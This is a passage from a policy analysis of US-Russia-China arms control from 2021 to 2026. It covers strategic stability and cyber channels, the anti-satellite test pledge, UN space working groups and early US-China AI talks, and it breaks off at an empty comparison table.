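New START was due to expire in February 2021. The Trump administration wanted progress toward a broader agreement, covering all warheads and including China, before extending the treaty. President Biden extended it for five years without conditions. On June 16, 2021, he and President Putin met in Geneva and promised an "integrated" dialogue to prepare for future arms control, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021).

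Ryabkov and Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, led rounds in Geneva on July 28 and September 30. In September they created two expert groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". They did not explain what the second title meant. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, suggested that the group might cover precise long-range conventional weapons and tactical nuclear weapons. Interfering with a satellite or a command computer would also count as an action with strategic effects, so the title left room for space and cyber without committing Washington to negotiate on either.

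Russia called its own plan a new "security equation". In *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s remarks*, Ryabkov (2020) said it should cover nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, especially those one side could use in a first strike to weaken the other's deterrent. In a later article, Ryabkov (2021) added missile defenses and space.

The idea follows from the logic of a first strike. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 single-warhead nuclear missiles in silos, so neither gains by firing first. If A also had 100 precise non-nuclear missiles, each with a 50% chance of destroying a silo, it could use them to destroy about 50 of B's missiles, then fire 50 nuclear missiles at the remaining silos. At a 90% success rate, B would have about five missiles left and A would have 50. If A's defenses could stop five missiles, B could not retaliate. Yet the two countries would have counted as equal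 under a treaty that covered only nuclear missiles. A would also need to see which silos had survived, probably by satellite, so the calculation has to include space too.

Ryabkov was right about that danger, but his article did not explain how many interceptors should count as one missile, or how to count a satellite jammer. His 2020 proposal to count weapons that threaten each side's national territory also favored Russia. It would have covered American nuclear bombs in Europe, which could reach Russia, but left out most of Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which could not reach the United States. Washington particularly wanted to limit those Russian weapons.

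The United States had several reasons to keep the subjects separate. It did not want to limit missile defenses, which its officials said were meant for Iran and North Korea, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*. Combining the subjects would have let Russia hold up nuclear cuts until the United States made concessions, as the Soviet Union had tried to do over Reagan's missile defense program. American officials also thought that space weapons were almost impossible to define, whereas nuclear warheads could be counted.

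| Subject | Moscow's position | Washington's position |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses | Part of the equation | No limits |
| Non-nuclear weapons that could hit silos | Part of the equation | Agreed to discuss "capabilities" without naming them |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Count those that threaten the other side's territory | Count every warhead |
| Russia's new long-range nuclear weapons | Limit those outside New START only in exchange for American concessions | Limit them |
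| Space | Part of the equation, starting from the PPWT | Rules of behavior |
| Cyber operations | Part of the equation, at least in principle | Separate talks, mainly about crime |

The word "integrated" had let the talks begin with none of this resolved, much as the phrase "in their interrelationship" had in 1985. By December 2021, Ryabkov wrote, the delegations had mostly discussed how to organize the dialogue and what each side felt threatened by. The third round, on January 10, 2022, dealt with Russia's military activities near Ukraine and its demands for security guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Interfax's *Moscow invites Washington to develop new security equation (Part 2)* reported that on February 17 Moscow complained in writing that Washington was focusing only on nuclear weapons, contrary to what the presidents had agreed in Geneva.

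### Why cyber had its own channel

Cyber talks had begun before the Geneva summit. In May 2021 criminals using ransomware forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast, to shut down. American officials believed the attackers were in Russia and wanted Moscow to stop them. Diplomats who negotiate missile limits cannot order arrests, so the two countries' security councils handled the talks. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Russian council, led for Russia, and Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, led for the United States.

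PIR Center, writing from the Russian side, gives another reason for the separate channel. It says Moscow wanted to revive the broad 2013 working group, but Washington preferred something less ambitious and less public. That seems plausible, since Congress had attacked Trump's idea of a joint cybersecurity unit in 2017 and Biden had a specific request to make.

Moscow was less committed to a single negotiation than its slogan suggested. On July 28, 2021, Ryabkov told reporters that the stability talks had covered cyber that day but would not necessarily do so again. He also said the two governments had no experience to show whether a binding cyber agreement was worth pursuing, according to TASS's *Russia, US launch cybersecurity dialogue, three rounds already held, says diplomat* (2021).

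By February 2022 the cyber officials had held five consultations. Romashkina complained that the Americans kept to ransomware, while Russia also wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. The two sides exchanged lists of the civilian infrastructure each considered critical, but PIR Center found no sign that they went much further. Attacks on command systems, the cyber subject most relevant to nuclear war, therefore had no clear place in either track. The security councils were focused on cybercrime, and the nuclear negotiators had not decided whether to cover cyber.

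### Arrests and what became of them

The separate channel did produce results. In Geneva, Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware gangs and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. By September the two governments were again exchanging evidence under a 1999 treaty on criminal cases, which they had barely used for years. That autumn, after three years of backing rival UN resolutions on cyber norms, they jointly proposed one, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December.

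On January 14, 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service announced that it had arrested members of REvil at the United States' request. The gang had attacked thousands of companies through the software supplier Kaseya. Police detained 14 suspects. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official credited the channel and said one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

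The arrests came four days after the third round of stability talks, while Russian forces were gathered near Ukraine. Moscow may have wanted to remind Washington what it could lose by imposing sanctions. The American official said the White House saw no connection, but declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives.

Eight of the 14 suspects went to court, on charges involving stolen payment card data rather than the well-known ransomware attacks. A court sentenced four of them to prison in October 2024. The other four received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were released because of time already served, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

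Even so, Washington got more from this channel in a few months than from the 2013 links in three years. Washington asked for something specific, and Moscow could comply without admitting anything because the suspects were private criminals. Xi Jinping could similarly promise in 2015 to stop commercial hacking that China denied doing. Moscow would have found it much harder to grant a request to remove Russian military code from a command network.

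### The invasion and the end of New START

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Within two days the State Department suspended the stability dialogue, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*. According to Khramov, the White House also left the cyber group in March. He told the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that Russia had just sent the White House proposals for jointly protecting critical infrastructure, TASS reported. Adlam's *The US won’t cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore* quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying that the ransomware channel was "not active" because of the war.

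Keeping cyber separate helped officials get to work quickly, but it did not keep the talks going. The United States stopped both the cyber and the strategic stability talks because of the war in Ukraine, not because of a dispute within either, and a combined dialogue would surely have ended too. New START notices continued for another year because the treaty required them, and missile launch notices continue today.

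Some contact on cyber also continued. Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyber policy, later said that he still met Russian counterparts and that Washington maintained a channel, but he gave no details, according to TASS's *US maintains contact with Russia on cybersecurity issues, diplomat says*.

The two governments could not agree on when to restart the nuclear talks. CGTN's *Russian foreign ministry says dialogue with U.S. on strategic stability formally 'frozen'* (2022) reports that in April 2022 a Russian official called the dialogue formally "frozen" and said it could resume once Russia had finished its operation in Ukraine. Air Force Times reported that in 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to discuss what would replace New START without first settling other disputes. Ryabkov answered that Washington would first have to genuinely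 improve its policy toward Russia, according to TASS's *United States grasps clarity of Russian approach to strategic stability dialogue*.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used. Their dialogue was supposed to prepare a successor, but in the five years available the delegations met only three times, all within less than six months.

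The expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, also weakened the legal protection of satellites. It ended the promise, first made in 1972, not to interfere with the satellites used to check compliance with such limits.

### One meeting with China

In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said Beijing would join nuclear talks "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, a cut from about 6,000 warheads to about 300. Saalman reports in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control* that American officials indicated in 2021 that China was willing to discuss strategic stability. Arranging a meeting took two more years.

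Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, in Washington on November 6, 2023. Space was on the agenda with nuclear weapons from the start. The State Department said that Stewart asked for more openness and for practical steps to reduce risks in several domains, including nuclear weapons and outer space. The governments announced no agreement on either.

In July 2024 China said it was suspending further consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives the same reason that the two countries had not met again on nuclear arms control.

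The explanation fits Beijing's habit of canceling military contacts over Taiwan, but China probably also saw little to gain. The meeting had produced nothing that Beijing would regret losing. A country with a much smaller arsenal may rely on secrecy to protect its weapons, so the openness Stewart wanted would have hurt China more than the United States. In 2026, officials from the two countries met quietly at international gatherings to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. That November, the two countries' leaders and Putin announced the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

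### Keeping hackers out of nuclear command systems

Meanwhile, American and Russian experts outside government had begun discussing cyber threats to nuclear weapons systems, which the official tracks did not cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization, and a Moscow institute hosted their meetings from 2019 to 2021. Their main proposal, published in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), was that each country should not hack the other's nuclear weapons or the networks that command them and warn of attack. PIR Center (2021) also published a call for the two governments to give up cyber operations against these systems.

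The NTI experts would ban both spying and preparing for an attack in these networks, because the two look alike. Any intrusion would then break the rule, so nobody would have to guess its purpose.

Intelligence agencies have reason to object. The experts reply that anything a spy learned from a rival's command network would probably not be decisive. This is their weakest argument, because access to that network might provide the best available evidence that the rival is not preparing to attack. A government that gave up this source could become more nervous in a crisis. It might also want to keep the option of disabling enemy missiles before launch, which requires gaining access in advance.

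A pledge would also change what an intrusion means. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 21 intrusions into a command network are spying and one is preparation for an attack. An officer who finds an intrusion can reasonably put the chance that it is preparation for an attack at about 5%. If a pledge stops 18 of the 20 spies but not the attacker, the officer will see far fewer intrusions, but the chance that any one of them is preparation for an attack rises to a third.

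The officer is right to be more worried, because governments that mean no harm now mostly avoid such intrusions. But an intrusion from a third country would also cause more alarm than before. The experts therefore want the two governments to use their cyber link within hours of finding anything suspicious, whereas in 2016 Washington took months to send its first message. The experts also warn that the NRRC link was not built to survive a nuclear crisis.

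The pledge would also need to specify which systems it covers. One satellite may warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles, and one network may carry orders to both kinds of forces. A military trying to disrupt its enemy's conventional operations could therefore enter a nuclear system without knowing it. The experts recommend defining which systems serve which purpose and separating them where possible, though they admit this would be expensive. A detailed list would also help the other side find the systems.

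They concede that verification may be impossible, and suggest that each government could start with its own public "non-targeting pledge". In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin similarly agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Neither could check that the other had complied, and either could have reversed the change within minutes. A cyber pledge would be somewhat stronger, because a government caught inside a command network would have visibly broken it, although it could still deny responsibility.

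Each government could adopt another of the NTI proposals without the other side's agreement. It would require the officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear forces. This would prevent an intelligence officer from starting a nuclear crisis without the president's knowledge. But if the other side knew about the rule, it might treat any intrusion it traced to that government as the president's decision.

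## Rules for behavior in space and the antisatellite test moratorium, 2018–2026

On April 18, 2022, less than two months after the United States suspended its stability talks with Russia, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that American forces would stop destroying satellites in missile tests. The pledge was unilateral, so the United States could make it without Russia's agreement despite the war in Ukraine. Russia and China had for years proposed banning certain objects from orbit. Western governments had argued that this would not work, and they were now proposing rules for behavior instead.

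### From banning objects to judging conduct

In 2018 and 2019 a UN group of 25 experts tried the older approach once more, discussing what a binding treaty on space weapons should contain. The group needed consensus for its report and did not reach it. Russia blamed the United States, which had been rejecting the Russian-Chinese draft treaty (the PPWT) for more than ten years.

Washington had no alternative to offer. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, this often left American diplomats on the defensive in General Assembly votes on space. Britain supplied an alternative in 2020 by leading a resolution that asked governments which actions in space they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. The Assembly adopted it that December, with Russia and China voting against.

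Like the UN expert report of 2013, the focus on behavior let governments discuss space security without first agreeing on what a space weapon is. One objection is that "responsible" can mean whatever the speaker likes. Samson and West (2025), in *Space Security in Geneva*, report that China told a UN group to discuss what is legal or illegal instead. A rule that names one specific act avoids this vagueness. It is harder to answer the complaint that rules about behavior let every government keep its weapons, which suits the countries with the best ones.

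### Four satellites and their debris

Britain's resolution did not single out any act. The strongest candidate for a specific rule was destroying a satellite with a missile launched from Earth, because the fragments endanger every country's satellites, including those of the country that fired the missile. Four countries have destroyed satellites this way since 2007.

| Date | Country and target | Altitude | Trackable pieces | How long they stayed up |
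|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China, an old weather satellite | 865 km | 3,536 | Expected to last for decades |
| February 2008 | United States, a failed spy satellite | About 250 km | About 175 | Less than two years |
| March 2019 | India, one of its own satellites | About 280 km | About 130 | About three years |
| November 2021 | Russia, a dead Soviet satellite | About 480 km | More than 1,800 | Some still up years later |

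The Chinese figures come from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The foundation, an American nonprofit that tracks space security, counts debris as trackable if it is more than 10 centimeters across. *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia's Anti-Satellite Missile Test* (Panda 2021) gives the altitude of the Russian test, and another Secure World Foundation fact sheet gives its debris count. The United States described its own shootdown as a safety measure, not a test.

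Altitude matters so much because of air resistance. There is a little air even at these heights, and it slows each fragment until it falls. For a fragment in a circular orbit, the rate at which it loses height is roughly:

ρ × (C × A / m) × √(G × M × r)

Here ρ is the density of the air, A the fragment's cross-sectional area, m its mass, and C a drag coefficient of about 2.2. G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, and r the fragment's distance from the Earth's center. The square root barely changes between altitudes of 250 and 865 kilometers, but in a standard model of the atmosphere, the air is about a hundred times less dense at 480 kilometers than at 250, and about a hundred times less dense again at 865.

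A fragment that presents 200 square centimeters to the air for each kilogram of its mass would lose about 12 kilometers of altitude a day at 250 kilometers. It would lose about 50 kilometers a year at 480 kilometers and about half a kilometer a year at 865 kilometers. Lighter, flatter pieces fall faster. All fragments fall faster when the sun is active, because its radiation heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand.

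Even a low-altitude test can leave long-lived debris. The collision throws some fragments forward, and the extra speed carries them into long, oval orbits that climb hundreds of kilometers above the point of impact. They dip back into thicker air on each orbit, but they can take years to lose the extra height. India said in 2019 that the debris from its test would fall within weeks. Most of it did fall quickly, but the last tracked piece took about three years.

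According to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), antisatellite tests by these four countries, including earlier Soviet and American tests, had produced 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris by 2026, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. China's 2007 test produced about half of the 6,904 pieces.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes 73% of all tracked debris in orbit to 20 sources, including the 2007 test, a 2009 collision between an American and a Russian satellite, and several rocket stages that exploded when leftover fuel ignited. Ending antisatellite tests would not reduce debris from other sources, but test debris is the easiest kind to prevent because a government can do so by not testing.

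Debris can also affect nuclear stability, though less directly than an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimeter are in orbit, and warns that a collision with one could damage satellites used for nuclear command. A government that lost such a satellite during a crisis might suspect an attack. The main American warning satellites orbit far above the debris from antisatellite tests, so reconnaissance satellites in low orbits are at greater risk.

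### What the pledge leaves free

The United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment 2022). The promise covers only testing, and only tests that are destructive and use direct-ascent missiles.

| Action | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite with a missile from Earth, as a test | Yes | This is the act the pledge names |
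| Firing the same missile at an empty point in space | No | It destroys nothing |
| Hitting a target that falls back without entering orbit | No | The target is not a satellite |
| Destroying a satellite with another satellite | No | The weapon is already in orbit |
| Jamming a satellite or blinding it with a laser | No | There is no missile |
| Moving close to another country's satellite | No | There is no missile and nothing breaks |
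| Destroying an enemy's satellite in a war | No | It is not a test |
| Building and deploying antisatellite missiles | No | The pledge concerns only testing |

The third row is a large gap. China tested the missile system it had used in 2007 again in 2010 and 2013, against targets that fell back to Earth, according to The Space Review. China called these missile defense tests, and they left no long-lasting debris. Engineers can learn much of what they need for an antisatellite weapon this way, because these targets, like satellites, move very fast through space and the interceptor has to find and hit them. The United States tests its own missile defense interceptors against similar targets, and it used one to destroy the satellite in 2008.

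The United States therefore gave up little by making the pledge. The Secure World Foundation welcomed it as formalizing what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment adds that the United States had not announced any plans since the Cold War to field a missile dedicated to destroying satellites.

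Militaries at war today mostly use methods that the pledge does not cover. The Secure World Foundation found in 2026 that only nondestructive means of attacking satellites were in use in current wars. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists large-scale jamming by Russia and Iran, as well as spoofing (sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real).

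Raju points out that international law also contains no explicit duty to announce a close approach to another country's satellite or to keep a certain distance from it. This leaves room for alarming interpretations. In March 2025 an American general described maneuvers by five Chinese satellites as practicing "dogfighting", or close combat between aircraft. Raju objects that all five satellites belonged to China and that nothing about the maneuvers showed preparation for combat. Later that year the United States carried out agreed close approaches with British and French satellites, which all three governments called successful.

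These gaps are the more worrying ones for nuclear stability. A country planning a first strike would want to blind its enemy's warning satellites, and it could try to do so with a jammer, a laser or another satellite without breaking the pledge. Supporters can reply that nobody has found a way to verify a ban on those methods, whereas the American military could accept a ban on one kind of test and other countries could verify it.

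### How other countries would know

The Russian test of 2021 shows how the checking works:

1. Warning satellites detect the heat of the missile's engine and show where it took off.
2. Radars that had been tracking one satellite find a cloud of objects in its place.
3. Analysts calculate an orbit for each piece. When they run these orbits backward, the paths meet at one point at one moment.
4. They compare that point and moment with the missile's flight and the satellite's last known orbit.

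The same day, U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) identified the missile's target and reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their capsules. Russia confirmed the test the next day.

Private companies and other governments also track objects in orbit, so they can check for themselves whether the United States is keeping its pledge, which they could not do with a pledge against jamming. The State Department described the pledge as "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

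Detecting a test does not ensure that the country responsible is penalized, though. Russia went ahead with its test even though it had every reason to expect that other countries would see it. It faced a great deal of criticism but no serious penalty.

### The vote and the countries outside

On December 7, 2022, the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment as the United States. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

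The resolution is not binding, so governments still have to make the commitment themselves. By 2023, 34 countries had joined the United States, according to the Stimson Center. Space.com reported in *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests* that 26 aerospace companies declared their support that November.

The pledge is weaker than its long list of supporters suggests. Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* noted that, of the first seven countries to join, only the United States had shown that it could destroy a satellite. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have shown this ability, have not joined.

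Russia argues that a ban on tests leaves the weapons themselves unrestricted and favors the United States, which has already tested. China makes a similar argument. On October 21, 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that voluntary rules had failed to stop countries from putting weapons in space, and criticized "selective arms control", according to Xinhua. He called the PPWT the only proposal for a legal agreement on space weapons.

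Both governments are right that Washington chose a limit it could easily accept. But China could have accepted it too, since it had not hit another satellite in years. China more likely stayed out because joining would endorse the approach the United States prefers to the PPWT and give up something Beijing might trade later. Russia has the same incentive to stay out.

India has long said it wants a legally binding treaty on space. It has destroyed only one satellite, and it probably also wants to keep the option of testing again while China remains free to test.

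### Whether the pledge restrained anyone

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite in a missile test since November 2021. In July 2026 Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian government lawyer, said that national pledges had helped prevent further tests, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026).

The absence of missile tests against satellites since the pledge is weak evidence that it had an effect. Countries hit four satellites with missiles in the 15 years from 2007 through 2021. If such tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the four and a half years after the pledge would be about 30%. Starting the count in 2007, a year with a test, makes the rate look high. Counting from 1986, the year after the United States first destroyed a satellite with a missile, gives four tests in 36 years and raises the chance of a gap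 this long to about 60%.

Even without the pledge, the motives of the four countries would explain the gap in tests. The United States had not planned another such test. China had switched to targets that fall back to Earth. Russia and India had recently shown that their missiles worked, so they had less to gain from another test. There is no public evidence that any government prepared a test and dropped it because of the pledge.

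The pledge could still matter. The Secure World Foundation cites reports that China may have a new antisatellite missile. If it does, its engineers will want to test it, and the prospect of foreign criticism may persuade them to aim at a target that falls back to Earth rather than at a satellite. The Space Review argues that criticism probably had this effect after 2007, with some help from the American shootdown of 2008. If so, criticism changed China's conduct long before anyone made a pledge. The 2022 vote adds to this pressure by showing in advance how many governments would object.

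### Russia's veto of April 2024

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. A nuclear explosion in orbit would disable satellites indiscriminately, and its radiation would keep damaging others for months. An American test in 1962 crippled several satellites in this way. The pledge on missile tests does not apply to a bomb already in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them on the ground.

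The United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the treaty's ban and to call on governments not to develop such weapons. On April 24, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favor, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia denied the accusation and said the text should have covered weapons of every kind. In May it proposed its own draft with that broader scope, which received seven of the nine votes it needed.

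Russia's explanation is not very convincing, because it could have voted for the narrow text and then proposed the wider one. The Western governments that opposed the wider text were consistent, since they had never accepted a ban on weapons they could not define. Russia is still bound by the Outer Space Treaty despite its veto, but the veto shows that a rule both superpowers had accepted in 1967 could no longer pass the Security Council once one of them suspected the other of planning to break it.

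### Golden Dome and the first declared weapons in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the construction of Golden Dome, a missile shield planned to include space-based interceptors. Earlier American shields were officially meant to counter small arsenals such as North Korea's. Golden Dome is supposed to stop Russian and Chinese missiles too, which makes it closer in ambition to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Many experts doubt that the space-based interceptors would work reliably. Trump put the cost at $175 billion, while Raju cites independent estimates from $161 billion to $542 billion.

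Part of the difficulty is that a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so each interceptor would be within reach of a particular launch site only briefly. The shield would need a great many interceptors to have enough in position at any moment.

A space-based interceptor that can hit a missile could probably also hit a satellite, which follows a more predictable path. The 2022 pledge would not cover the interceptor, because it would be launched from orbit rather than from Earth. The United States could therefore destroy a satellite with one in a test without breaking the pledge, although the debris would be just as dangerous.

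A Russian official said in January 2025 that the project ended the prospects for cutting strategic nuclear weapons. In May Russia and China jointly condemned it for turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". Raju is more cautious about the project's effect on Russian and Chinese arsenals, because both countries were already modernizing their nuclear forces. The project also puts America's allies in an awkward position, since they have led the campaign for responsible behavior in space. Canada was the only ally to take a public position on it in 2025, when its defense minister said Canada should join.

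That autumn the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the yearly UN resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space (PAROS). American diplomats objected that the resolution mentioned the PPWT, which they called "a failure". The United States had voted against the resolution in 2018 for much the same reason. Since it objected to part of the text, it could have abstained, as Ukraine did. By voting no in the year it launched Golden Dome, the United States made it easy for Russia and China to say that it wanted an arms race.

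The first American weapons in orbit that Washington acknowledged were separate from Golden Dome's interceptors. On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States already "has on-orbit space control weapons" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). *It’s official* (Randolph, 2026) reported that they were meant to counter threats from Russia and China. Meink did not say what the weapons do, and they may jam satellites without breaking anything.

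The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association reads this as a sign that the weapons may be meant for use against foreign satellites that help an enemy find targets, as well as to protect American ones. The day after Schiess spoke, CNN reported that Russia had given Iran this kind of help, providing satellite intelligence before an Iranian missile strike on a U.S. base in Saudi Arabia in March.

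As far as is publicly known, deploying these weapons broke no agreement, since the Outer Space Treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit. In 2008 an American delegate had told the UN that nobody could define a space-based weapon. In 2026 American officials used that term for their own satellites. They did not define it, and a government can label its own equipment more easily than it can agree with its rivals on how to label theirs. Still, the announcement made the 2008 argument seem less like an objection on principle.

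Li, the Chinese ambassador, cited it in October as proof that voluntary rules do not work. The American pledge did not cover weapons in orbit, so it could hardly have kept them out. A treaty like the PPWT would have banned them only for countries that joined, and the United States would not have joined.

### One UN group in place of two

Diplomats have meanwhile tried to bring the two approaches together. In December 2021 the General Assembly created an open-ended working group to recommend rules of responsible behavior. *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (2025), by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes the group's tasks as reviewing existing law, considering threats and submitting a report. The group met four times in 2022 and 2023. Russia objected to the draft report at the last session, and the group ended without a report. Its chairman,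 Hellmut Lagos of Chile, could only issue a summary on his own responsibility.

A group of 25 government experts had more success in 2023 and 2024, adopting a report by consensus. Its task was to discuss the elements of a binding treaty, the subject Russia preferred. According to a guide for students, WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), the experts agreed that future measures should consider "capabilities, activities and behaviours", which kept every approach open. They mainly recommended that governments study the report and continue the discussion. The experts attempted less than the working group had, which is probably one reason they could all accept the report.

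In December 2023 the UN General Assembly approved two working groups, one on behavior and the other on a treaty. It had done much the same for cyber in 2018, when Russia and the United States each got a forum. This time Brazil and Egypt persuaded governments to merge the two groups before they started. The Assembly's *Open-ended Working Group on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024) records the decision, dated December 2. The merged group is to hold two five-day sessions in Geneva every year from 2025 through 2028, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*.

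After the merger, the argument continued inside the group. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) describes how delegates spent the first session, in April 2025, failing to adopt an agenda. They disagreed mainly over an item that put voluntary and binding measures side by side. Russia also said the group could not begin substantive work until it had settled all its procedures. Some governments insisted on adopting a program of work together with the agenda, but delegates could not write the program until they had an agenda.

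In July 2025, delegates resolved the impasse by splitting the discussion into two tracks. The group would consider subjects such as destroying satellites and protecting civilian services twice, once as possible law and once as possible voluntary rules. Samson and West see a risk of duplication but think the split kept both camps in the talks. They also note that delegates avoided mentioning Golden Dome by name and that the American delegation spoke only once, to reply to another country. Russia argued that international law applies in space only in peacetime, which would exclude the law of war and its protection of civilians.

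The next session, from July 6 to 10, 2026, dealt with more specific proposals. Pakistan submitted draft text for both a treaty and voluntary rules, covering the use of force, deliberate damage to satellites and unannounced approaches. VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, suggested that governments take precautions so that their lasers do not harm other countries' sensors. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) proposed that governments use the UN's existing register of satellites to mark those that provide essential civilian services. An attacker could then not claim ignorance, but it could also use the register to identify the satellites whose loss would harm a country most.

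The old division is partly fading. The European Union had long favored voluntary rules, but in August it told the Conference on Disarmament that it wanted them alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026).

Canada's proposal to turn the test pledge into a treaty is the most developed idea for combining the approaches. Schmeichel compared it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Governments had wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground ones, so they banned only the tests that everyone could detect. A treaty on antisatellite tests would similarly prohibit only the tests, which tracking networks can detect, and would not cover jammers, lasers or weapons in orbit.

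Canada lacks the support from the main testing powers that the 1963 treaty had. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted that treaty, and they finished it with Britain in under two weeks of talks in Moscow, outside the UN. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, two voted against even a voluntary commitment and a third abstained. Canada and its supporters could conclude a treaty without those three, but apart from the United States it would bind mostly countries that have never conducted such a test.

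The working group scheduled its fourth session for November 2026, halfway through its term, and its recommendations are due in mid-2028. It must adopt them by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States can each block a recommendation for a test ban.

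## AI enters great-power talks, 2023–2026

The United States and China discussed AI directly, outside the UN groups where any government can block a text. At their November 2023 meeting in California, President Biden and President Xi restored military contacts and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and there is no public record of a second round before Biden left office.

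When the two leaders met in Peru that November, they did agree on one sentence affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Russia was not part of the statement. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises.

Both governments gave up little by making the promise, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision. The promise also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still judge whether sensors show a real attack, rank the possible responses and draft the order, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer's warning of five missiles partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. A president who sees only a program's conclusion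 has less information with which to question it. A foreign government also cannot check whether the person in charge is making the decision or just approving the system's recommendation.

### The September 2026 agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September they were under more pressure to show results, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Both governments at first treated deliberate limits as a trick to help the other country, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called fears about advanced AI a conspiracy to benefit China, and Chinese state-backed media said the warnings from Anthropic's chief executive were fearmongering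 that would benefit the United States.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). An alert system had the advantage of not slowing either country's AI development. Greer said that export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion, although Beijing has long wanted them reconsidered.

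Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published the results on September 25 and 26. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes its main passage on AI in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

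| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
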